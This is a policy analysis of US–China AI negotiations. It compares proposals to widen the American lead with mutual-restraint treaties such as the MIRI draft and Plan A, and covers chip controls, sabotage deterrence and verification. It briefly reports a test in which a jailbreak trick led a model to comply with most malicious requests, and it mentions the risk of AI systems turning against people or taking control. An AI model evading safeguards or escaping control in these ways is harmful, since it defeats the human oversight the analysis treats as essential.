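Talks between unequal parties may also go more smoothly. I. William Zartman and Jeffrey Rubin collected case studies in *Power and Negotiation* (2000), including Canada's trade talks with the United States and Andorra's with the European Community. They found that unequal parties often negotiated more productively than equal ones, which tended to get stuck defending their status. But China would fear that an AI agreement would leave it at America's mercy, a fear Andorra had no reason to have about a customs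 agreement with Europe.

John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) explains why a dominant state might offer generous terms. A state that has just won a major war knows its advantage will fade. If it binds itself to rules while it is strong, weaker states have less reason to resist, and the order it prefers may outlast its dominance. His best example is the United States after 1945, which tied itself to western Europe and Japan through alliances and economic institutions.

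### What each proposal wants a lead for

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, describes two possible futures in *2028* (2026). It puts the present US lead over China at several months or more. In the future it prefers, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 and the lead is still growing. This gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules for advanced AI and gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, trade and other disputes. In the other future, China is only a few months behind. Companies in both countries feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks they are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large.

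Chris McGuire sets out the clearest plan for widening the lead and then negotiating in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that gives his own view. McGuire worked on AI policy toward China in the Biden White House. He thinks China is eight months behind and will not accept real limits while it believes it can catch up. He would tighten export controls until the lead reached 18 or 24 months. He expects that China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, even modest ones, and would keep its own promises because superior American models could detect cheating. Until then, he would limit any talks to safety and refuse to discuss export controls.

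Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the lead mainly because it would give American companies time to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies should improve their models more slowly, because an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. He proposes outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments, though he says the order need not be strict. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the slowdown must be "limited by the lead" that American companies have, because a longer one would let Chinese projects overtake them.

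Amodei therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, lists his measures, which include restricting sales of chips and chipmaking equipment and protecting models against theft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) repeated in November that the United States should seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". He wants to do both at once, so his plan is less clearly a proposal to widen the lead first and negotiate afterwards than McGuire's is.

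A government that wants to use its lead as leverage in negotiations has to keep most of it, which limits how much it can slow down. If the United States is 18 months ahead and slows down for a year while China does not, it may have a lead of only about six months when it negotiates with Beijing.

The plan leads to an agreement only if the United States widens its lead, China notices, and refusing a deal becomes worse for China than accepting one. The United States must also still want a deal at that point, and China must believe that the United States would keep its side.

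### Can chip controls widen the lead?

American companies design the best AI chips, and companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply most of the manufacturing, memory and machinery. The United States and its partners restrict sales to China of the chips and the equipment for making them. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to the chips and equipment the most significant factor Washington can control in the gap.

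An advantage in compute can also compound, because researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to better training methods, and AI systems now do a growing share of that research. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. It also cites an estimate that with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

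Eleven times as much compute is about three and a half doublings. If compute doubles every six months in both countries, as in Gan's example, China would reach any given American level roughly 21 months late. That is close to the lead McGuire wants, but the estimate assumes that China uses its chips no better than the Americans do. China could shorten the delay if its government concentrated chips on one project or if a Chinese company copied American methods.

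ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. One way they follow it is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. If these accounts were blocked, Chinese researchers could still learn from published work, new hires and gossip. Better enforcement might therefore add only part of the extra seven months to the American lead.

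Chips reach China's developers by other routes too. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chinese companies also rent restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, because the law covers selling a chip but not using one remotely. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to extend the law to remote use, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

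Opponents argue that the controls push China to build its own chip industry, so a wider lead now means less leverage later. Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls began. It adds that China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and cannot make enough fast memory. It also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the idea that importing American chips would slow China's progress toward self-sufficiency.

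Evidence since then supports part of each argument. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that President Trump has been open to selling China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, and that Beijing has avoided buying it to develop its own industry. China evidently wants self-reliance even when Washington offers it chips, so lifting the controls would not end its effort to make its own. But the controls have surely made dependence on American chips look riskier, and they guarantee Chinese chipmakers customers that might otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

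China can also retaliate. It supplies many components for American data centres, as well as rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for missiles and electronics. In 2025 it agreed to keep exporting rare earths in return for lower tariffs. A serious tightening of chip controls might end that truce, which is partly why the Trump administration has held back from harsher action against smuggling and distillation.

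Tighter controls could probably widen the American lead for a few years, but they would reduce trade and are unlikely to widen the lead permanently. How long the lead is expected to last matters as much for bargaining as its size. If Beijing thinks it will make enough good chips in five years, it may prefer enduring a bad period to signing terms that would outlast it.

### Would China notice the gap?

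China can see how good the released American models are. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. A few more releases like Mythos Preview would probably convince Beijing that it was falling behind.

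Unreleased models are harder to judge, and the kind of slowdown Amodei wants might keep the most capable ones inside companies for longer. Washington would then have to prove its strength another way, without showing China which weaknesses to repair.

McGuire's plan also depends on Beijing concluding from the gap that it cannot catch up and should negotiate. Beijing might instead decide to spend more, steal more or try to stop the American project. The earlier it notices the gap, the more time it has to do these things.

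### Would refusing become worse than signing?

A large lead in AI models may hurt China less than the plan assumes. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how an advantage in models would turn into military domination when a country's strength also depends on manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances. If the lead mattered little, racing from far behind might still be worth 7 to China in the example above, and China would turn down the unequal agreement. Bauschard also asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage.

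If the lead mattered enormously, China would have more reason to sign an agreement but also more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman call this the Manhattan Trap. The decisive advantage that makes superintelligence seem worth racing for would also undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents, so China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons to strike data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, hoping to keep the war limited.

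Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this danger in only three ways. Its rivals might not realise what was at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race them. It might hide the project, but data centres and their electricity supply are hard to hide. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but this would require a race so close that anyone who was careful would risk losing.

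Espionage creates a similar dilemma. If China can steal the model weights, it can keep up, and the United States wastes much of the money it spent on the lead. If security is tight enough to prevent theft, China loses a peaceful way to stay close and has more reason to use force. Tight security also tends to concentrate a project in a few places, which makes it easier to attack.

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes how the sabotage it expects could escalate from secretly spoiling a rival's training runs to cyberattacks on its data centres and finally to bombing them. The paper compares the result to nuclear deterrence, with each power holding back because the others could wreck its project. If that is right, a trailing state has an outside option that is better than losing. If sabotage is worth 7 to China, for example, it will refuse an agreement worth 6, however far ahead the United States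 is.

Sabotage could still lead to an agreement, but one in which both sides limit themselves because each could hurt the other, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972. The American lead would have less influence on the terms.

Supporters of controls have some good answers to this. Attacking American data centres would risk war with a nuclear power, and a secret cyberattack might delay a project by only a few weeks. Anthropic expects stronger AI to help defenders fix the weaknesses that Chinese hackers exploit, and it considers an overwhelming advantage a deterrent in itself. Katzke and Futerman agree that a close race is also dangerous. They also distinguish a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological lead, which they think need not provoke the same reaction.

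Beijing may not be able to tell a general American lead from a decisive one. The same chips and data centres serve both, and Anthropic says it expects transformative AI by 2028. Amodei was blunter in an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he wanted democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". A Chinese official who read these statements could reasonably conclude that the general lead was a step toward the decisive one.

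Sabotage therefore weakens the plan most where the promised lead is greatest. China probably would not go to war over an American lead of 12 to 24 months in ordinary commercial AI, but such a lead would also put much less pressure on China to sign an agreement.

McGuire's own history suggests that fear can also lead states to agree. He notes that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial on nuclear weapons until the Cuban missile crisis, and then reached two agreements within nine months. The crisis had badly frightened both governments. The American lead in warheads was still growing in absolute numbers but shrinking as a ratio, so it is hard to attribute the change to a widening lead. McGuire sensibly does not want to wait for a comparable AI disaster, but he offers little evidence that pressure alone would have the same effect.

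### Would the United States still want a deal?

The larger its lead, the less the United States needs an agreement in order to be careful. With an 18-month lead, its companies could slow down for a year on their own, as Amodei proposes. ChinaTalk thinks they could slow down more than most people assume. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would also have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the balance might barely change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing a deal with China. This is good for safety, but it removes one of Washington's reasons to negotiate.

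Some officials would not want to slow down at all. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump opposed calls to slow down because the United States was ahead, and said that "whoever wins AI wins". A president who believed that would see a two-year lead as a reason to keep racing until the United States had won.

Katzke and Futerman's game can show how a lead might have this effect. A mutual pause is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race 1. Going by their description, a state that advances alone should get 2 and a state that pauses alone should get 0, though their printed table seems to swap these two payoffs. A state should then pause if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. If a long lead made advancing alone safer, so that it was worth 9 to the leader, the leader should pause only if it thought this chance was more than 50 percent.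 If advancing alone were worth more than 10, the leader would do better to advance even if it were certain that its rival would pause.

But a lead does not remove every reason to negotiate, because a Chinese company could later publish the equivalent of a dangerous model that American companies had withheld. Anthropic reports that in 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when a common trick for evading safeguards was used, compared with 8 percent for American models. The United States would want an agreement on such models before Chinese models became that dangerous, however far ahead its own were.

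Ikenberry's argument gives the United States another reason to negotiate early. If it expects China to make its own chips eventually, it should want to settle the rules before then. That requires a president to give up some advantage now for the benefit of later presidents. American leaders did this after 1945 for allies whose help they needed against the Soviet Union, but Washington has much less reason of that kind to be generous to China.

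A wider lead is therefore more likely to produce an agreement that restricts terrorists or China than one that restrains both the United States and China. McGuire's plan requires the United States to accept at least modest limits on itself, because those limits are what China would gain from the agreement. He explains why China would want them, but not why the United States would accept them when it has a two-year lead.

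### Would China believe the promise?

In the earlier example, China gets 3 from racing far behind, 6 from an agreement that both sides keep and nothing from one that the United States breaks. It should sign only if it thinks Washington is more than 50 percent likely to keep its word. If the American lead became so large that the race was worth only 1 to China, a chance of about 17 percent would be enough, because China would have little to lose by trusting Washington.

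This helps the leverage argument more than its critics usually acknowledge, but it works only if China gives up nothing by signing that it could use later. A rival has most reason to distrust terms that remove its fallback options. If China also had to give up the ability to sabotage American projects, and that ability was worth 4, the required chance would rise to 67 percent. The same would be true if it had to stop developing its own advanced chips.

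Under McGuire's proposal, the United States would use its models to detect Chinese cheating and its power to punish it, but China would have no comparable way to check American compliance or punish violations. Ikenberry's institutions were meant to solve this problem by giving weaker states a say and making the leader's conduct visible, and he thought democracies were especially good at making promises of restraint. Western Europe accepted this arrangement after 1945, but the Soviet Union, whose position was closer to China's today, stayed outside it.

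Some of the American arguments for a lead also make American promises harder to believe. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes the 2024 essay, in which a coalition of democracies isolates its worst adversaries until they are "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". They would give up competing with democracies in return for the benefits of AI. This is almost exactly Gruber's go-it-alone power, with a side payment added. It also gives Beijing reason to think the lead is meant to end the rivalry on American terms. Shultz argues that such language inflames relations with the country whose cooperation on safety matters most.

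Chinese strategists are already suspicious of arms control. According to McGuire, leading Chinese military writers describe it as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and they think Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet decline. He takes this as evidence that dialogue will fail without pressure. But these views are at least as good a reason to expect that China would see an offer made after two years of maximum pressure as a continuation of that pressure.

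The two countries could start some of the work of making their promises believable before the lead widens. IFP, an American think tank that also wants to preserve the US lead, recommends using the existing dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on AI systems that speed up AI research, and to prepare ways of verifying limits. McGuire says that no agreement could be verified today. Waiting for a longer lead would not change this by itself, because inspectors and tamper-proof equipment that both sides trust take time to develop.

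Washington could also threaten to widen its lead instead of actually widening it. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will reject any deal that fixes it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to throttle China's progress to get mutual limits. Such a threat works only if signing a deal removes it. The United States would therefore have to be willing to negotiate over export controls, which McGuire rules out, and to give up some of the lead that controls could bring, as Hughes gave up most of the unfinished American ships in 1921.

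## Plan A and the MIRI draft: mutual restraint between unequal powers

Two American groups have drafted agreements under which the United States would give up part of its lead now, without widening it first. Both are forms of mutual restraint, in which the leading states limit themselves as well as others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft in November 2025 that would stop the race roughly where it stands. Plan A, published in July 2026 by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, would let China catch up under supervision.

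### The MIRI draft

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting the development of superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which might take decades. The agreement would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the individual calculations that chips perform. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

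The upper limit is low enough that Chinese and American companies have already passed it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the American gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴.

The agreement would ban anyone from keeping more computing power in one place than 16 H100s provide, except at monitored sites. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, about half its top speed in low-precision arithmetic, together they would take a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. Intelligence agencies and police would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. Because better algorithms could produce stronger systems without more chips, the agreement would also ban some AI research.

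Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". The same rules apply to both countries but affect them differently, and some favour the United States.

The United States gives up more under the training cap, because it has more chips and would otherwise be first to use them for stronger systems. But members could keep using existing AI, so American companies could still run the best models they had already trained, while a Chinese company could not lawfully train one as good. China would not fall further behind, but it would have to accept today's gap for as long as the halt lasted.

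Counting chips would be awkward for China because an honest declaration would show Washington how US export controls had failed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's computing power.

The research ban would probably bind the United States more tightly. Inspectors would enforce it partly through interviews and whistleblowers, and these work best where people can safely contradict their government.

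The two countries would at first be the only members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement, so neither could outvote the other. The American plan of 1946 would have let other countries outvote the Soviet Union.

Washington might sign in large part because the American lead is short. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, a company in a third country might catch up in a couple of years.

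Their other reason, the risk that AI causes human extinction, applies to both governments. Many experts put that risk at around 10 percent, which Scher and colleagues call unacceptable. In Aarne and Petrie's model, however, a state with an 80 percent chance of winning still slightly prefers to race at that level of risk. The draft depends on governments treating extinction as a much greater loss than the model assumes, and Scher and colleagues say the political will does not exist yet.

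### Plan A's slowdown

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes their call for a "verified slowdown" and co-author Thomas Larsen's hope of spreading the change over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

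The deal described in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* begins with each country declaring its computing infrastructure and the whole world stopping new training runs while governments negotiate. Training then resumes under joint rules.

*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by a blogger who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains those rules. The United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips. They also trace existing chips, of which the planners expect to find 98.5 percent, and move them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Companies then train stronger models under a ceiling that both countries raise together and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts, and spend years using those systems to work out how to make stronger ones safe.

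Companies would also have to publish their research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an employee of the AI evaluation group METR, explains that anyone could see almost everything a company's own researchers can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customers' data would stay protected. The employee would welcome this because outside evaluators currently have to justify each question in advance, and companies can black out the answers. But the United States would also give up "a huge chunk of its geopolitical lead against China".

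In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says one of the plan's main principles is to let other companies and countries catch up, because he thinks it is dangerous for a few executives or one president to control the strongest AI.

He also wants both governments to be able to undo the deal's effects. Each would put its new data centres where its rival could destroy them, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. Chips in these data centres would stop working without regular coded messages from the rival. If one side broke the deal, the other would destroy the violator's data centres and expect to lose its own. The two countries would keep some chips in storage, in the same proportions as before the deal, and these would survive.

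Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives the resulting shares of the world's computing power:

| | Before the deal | In 2040 | After both sides destroy new data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% | 80% |
| China | 8% | 20% | 8% |
| Other countries | 12% | 45% | 12% |
| Knowledge of algorithms | United States ahead | Shared | Shared |

The American advantage over China in computing power would fall from 10:1 to less than 2:1. Forethought calculates that the world's stock of chips would grow about 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040, so the American stock would still grow more than 4,000-fold.

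In Powell's terms, the United States would be agreeing to become a declining state. Destroying the new data centres would restore its advantage in chips, but nobody can take back published algorithms. American planners in 1946 had the same problem with information about how to make bombs.

### Why each government would sign

According to Astral Codex Ten, China signs because it shares American worries about the speed of change and is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". The United States signs after a series of alarming new models convinces it that events are out of control. It will not slow down alone because it expects China to carry on and gain an advantage.

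Kokotajlo gives Americans another reason in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published. He thinks a president might be able to use superintelligence to become a dictator at home, which is not possible with nuclear weapons.

Plan A assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while it requires China and other countries to behave believably. It gives a great deal of attention to why China would agree. In a bargain between unequal powers, the harder question is why the leading power, here the United States, would sign, and Plan A settles much of that by assumption.

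Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order of events. He told Lawfare in August 2026 that he regretted having nothing important happen before the deal with China, because serious American regulation would make a deal more likely. According to 80,000 Hours, he also thinks slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, which learn from them. If so, regulating first would shrink the United States' lead by less than the six-month estimate suggests, and a later treaty would mainly require it to keep rules it already had.

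### Terms that attract Beijing and repel Washington

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A makes an agreement attractive to China by giving it American algorithms, time to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. These are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. But if the deal preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as "technologically enforced containment". Better inspections would not solve this, because the governments would be arguing about who gains.

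Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A but shares the American worry that if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed the data centres, China would be much better placed to win the race than it is today. Forethought thinks the plan reduces the danger of AI taking control by more than it increases the danger of Chinese domination, but it would like versions that keep the balance of power closer to the present one.

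Friedman identifies a real conflict, but other terms are possible between the two he describes. The METR employee expects governments to settle for outside auditors with less than full access, who would expose dangerous practices without publishing every method. For safety reasons, Forethought suggests banning new data centres and chip factories while software improves slowly. The ban would presumably also leave the United States with most of the world's computing power. Friedman would start with smaller steps, including conditional relief from export controls.

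How much Washington would concede also depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. With Gan's payoffs, a state that was well ahead accepted an equal deal when the risk of catastrophe was high but refused it when the risk was lower. Friedman's objection is therefore strongest if the president thinks the danger is modest. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn against people under current conditions, and a president who agreed with him would consider losing the lead a small sacrifice.

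Beijing might not find the terms attractive either. Friedman suggests that Chinese leaders could understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to a consortium that exposed their research and limited their military. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to spread useful AI through the economy rather than build AI with general human-level abilities. A government with that goal has less reason to fear losing a race to superintelligence.

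The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that China may not feel it is losing. Chinese models are perhaps eight months behind, but China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and much else. One of Plan A's authors replied that the case for China signing would be significantly weaker if it caught up, or did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. This would also make the United States more interested, because the side that is falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal.

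That reply explains why one government or the other would usually want an agreement, but not why both would want one at the same time. That would happen only if they faced a shared danger large enough to outweigh the leader's expected gain from racing, or if they were unsure which of them was falling behind.

### The decisions that Plan A leaves open

The same essay calls Plan A half of a deal. The scenario describes in detail how governments would watch each other's data centres and could destroy them, but gives no procedure for deciding what to prohibit.

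In one episode, set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning while in use. American regulators think it is too dangerous because a model could acquire new abilities after passing its safety tests. Chinese regulators disagree. The American president calls Xi Jinping, they shout and threaten each other, and Xi accepts a ban that applies to both countries. In general, countries in the scenario ban whatever a majority of them consider unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

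The critic objects that states sign agreements partly to escape this kind of contest. Two governments that could wreck each other's economies would want to know beforehand how they would settle disputes. He suspects the omission of a dispute procedure is deliberate, since any procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

One author answered that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. He thinks research transparency and the threat of destruction would be better than the present situation, even if governments handled each dispute as it came. The critic replied that the lack of structure would discourage governments from signing.

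The critic is right about this, and the narrowing gap makes the problem worse. If bargaining power decides each dispute, China's influence will grow as it catches up. American negotiators would sign when their position was strongest but leave most of the important decisions until it was weaker. That gives the United States a reason to insist on written rules at the start and China a reason to wait.

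### Hidden projects and an unequal threat

Friedman reports that individual Plan A authors put its chance of happening at 3 to 15 percent, and that their analysis gives the agreement about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or suffering serious damage within ten years. 80,000 Hours later reported odds of 5 to 20 percent for Plan A or something like it. With a risk that high, both governments would care about the position a collapse would leave them in.

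The first danger is a secret project. Plan A describes one with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s, at a time when the world has about 200 million and uses roughly half of them for AI research. That size is plausible, since Epoch AI's middle estimate of the chips already smuggled into China is higher. But the smugglers were hiding chips from American officials overseas, whereas Plan A would put inspectors inside China.

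The secret project would have about one two-hundredth of the computing power of the open ones. According to Forethought, the authors estimate that ten times as much computing power makes AI research by AI systems about five times faster. At that rate, the secret project would need about 40 years to do what the open projects did in one. But it could also draw on published research, and the authors estimate that it would need somewhat over ten years.

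Some readers doubt this, because a better algorithm might let a small project overtake a large one. Plan A would steer companies toward advances that depend on large numbers of chips, so that a secret project could not copy them. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* adds that sudden advances that need little computing power have been rare. But that record reflects the work of human researchers, and Plan A would put billions of expert-level systems to work on science. Even if few of them worked on making AI more capable, they could make such advances more common.

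The scenario puts a secret project's chance of success at less than 10 percent. When this estimate came up on the AI Futures Project's blog, a commenter argued that China would gain from cheating even if it failed, because the deal would have slowed the United States. But China would get the same benefit if it complied, so the slowdown is a reason to sign the deal but a poor reason to cheat on it.

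Another reader asked whether the United States would have used up its lead by the end of the pause. One author said no, because by 2040 lie detectors and better monitoring would make everyone confident that no secret project existed. This answers the fear that China would pull ahead in secret, but it doesn't restore the lead the United States had before the deal, and the authors never intended it to.

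The second danger is that the agreement collapses openly. The world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033. At that point, Forethought calculates, a race that once would have taken a year could take two weeks because of the extra computing power. By 2040 it could take less than a day. Growing stocks of chips also limit how long Gan's pause can last, because they leave less time to respond to a breakout.

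The threat to destroy data centres has to deter cheating, and it is stronger when the United States makes it than when China does. If China cheated, the United States could destroy China's new data centres, lose its own and return to a ten-to-one advantage in computing power. If the United States cheated, carrying out the threat would ruin much of China's own economy and leave China further behind. Forethought doubts that Beijing would do it. The stored chips that reassure Washington about losing its lead therefore make China's threat less believable.

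Either side could also be tempted to use the threat for other purposes. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's did, Beijing might gain by destroying everyone's chips.

Some readers would prefer secrecy to publication. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one proposed putting Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones, and making it a crime to spread what they learned. Under this proposal, China would still catch up, but other countries would find it harder to do so. Another reader replied that if only the two governments knew a very efficient method, each could use it without the other finding out.

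### Mutual restraint compared with a nonproliferation bargain

Kokotajlo compares Plan A with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which he cites as a case of the leading power "sort of restraining itself". The comparison understates how much restraint he is asking for, because that treaty let the United States keep its weapons and build more.

| | Mutual restraint | Nonproliferation bargain |
|---|---|---|
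| Who accepts limits | The United States and China, then everyone else | Countries and groups outside a small club |
| What the trailing state receives | A slower or halted rival, and under Plan A also American research | A place in the club, or benefits for staying out of the race |
| What inspectors must check | Nearly all advanced chips and much of the research in the two strongest countries | Leaks from the club and secret projects outside it |
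| American lead over China that suits it | Short, but likely to grow | Almost any size that leaves China able to help |

Both proposals contain a nonproliferation bargain for third countries. The MIRI draft would offer them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions for those that refused. Plan A would give them data centres on their territory, use of the resulting systems and a share of the wealth.

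American and Chinese interests in mutual restraint overlap most when the US lead is short but both governments expect it to grow. With a six-month lead, the United States cannot gain much time by pausing alone, so it needs China's cooperation, whereas with a two-year lead it could slow down considerably on its own. China gains most from a tie when it expects to fall further behind. The overlap also depends on Washington fearing the race enough to give up the lead it expects.

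A nonproliferation agreement that includes China as a member requires much less of the leading country, so it can last even when that country's lead is larger. But if China fell too far behind for its help to matter, the United States would have more reason to treat it as one of the countries to exclude.

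## Why trailing states object to limits that would freeze the gap

In September 2026 Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for slower development of the most advanced AI. When a Reuters reporter asked about this on 14 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that everyone should promote "open and inclusive" development, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. His three-sentence answer, in the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026), neither accepts nor rejects a slowdown.

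Others in Beijing were blunter, because Amodei had combined his appeal with a call to keep advanced chips from China. The state-run newspaper Global Times called his essay a "'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). The same weekend, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article saying that some countries use their lead in AI and invoke national security to deny others advanced technology, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации в ответ на призыв замедлить*.

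This hostility did not extend to AI safety in general. On the day Guo spoke, Chinese authorities released the third version of their AI Safety Governance Framework (Zhang 2026, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). Chinese readers also get a fuller picture of Western AI safety writing than the Global Times editorial suggests. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, published in AI Frontiers, covers more than 60 mainland sources that discussed four Western essays on advanced AI. The sources' summaries were generally credible and urgent, though they often avoided US–China competition.

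### Chinese support for a pause

The Economist's *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) reported in May that Chinese diplomats had floated the idea of "pausing" AI development. It named no diplomat and gave no terms, so the report is weak evidence of an official position. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments" (quoted in *promising signals on ai governance from china*). He was talking about keeping AI systems under human control, which does not commit a government to stop building them.

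Chinese experts disagree with one another. Xue Lan, who advises the government, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, spoke at the US Capitol in April 2026 and called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it down. A Chinese AI engineer took nearly the opposite view in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, arguing that neither export controls nor races between models would stop the world's move toward more advanced AI. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that a pause Anthropic had discussed would be collective and verified, and would need both the United States and China.

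Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, thinks China's stated concern about AI safety is a performance meant to embarrass the Americans. That is possible, since a state gives up little by calling for restraint until someone offers terms for an agreement. But China's objections are specific enough to compare with possible terms.

### Four objections and their remedies

Critics of a freeze often make several complaints at once, and a concession that answers one may do nothing for another.

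| Objection | What would answer it | What the leader would give up |
|---|---|---|
| We would lose our chance to catch up | A ceiling that both sides may reach, or a limit that expires | Some or all of its lead |
| We would depend on the leader's technology | Chips, factories or model weights that the leader cannot take back | The power to punish by cutting off supply |
| The leader would write the rules | An equal say in drafting and changing them | Control of the terms |
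| The leader would cheat | Inspections of the leader, and first steps by the leader | Secrecy, and some safety if the other side cheats |

In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that countries should help the Global South build its AI capacity and "prevent creating new historical injustice in AI" (*Full text* (Xi, 2026)). Chinese strategists have a similar fear about China itself. Tong Zhao, an arms control expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that these strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior state. Zhao says officials are wary because of the "unequal treaties" of the 19th century, which forced China to open ports and surrender territory to foreign powers. They fear that a deal might slow China's development or lock it into second-tier status. India objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds.

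How far a trailing state can still catch up depends on the kind of limit. If all new training stops, as in the MIRI draft, each side keeps the models it has and the gap remains. If governments set a ceiling at the leader's present level, the trailing state can keep training until it reaches that level. A state six months behind would need about six months at the leader's past pace, or longer if it had relied on the leader's ideas. Adding an expiry date to a halt would help the trailing state less, because it would be just as far behind when training resumed.

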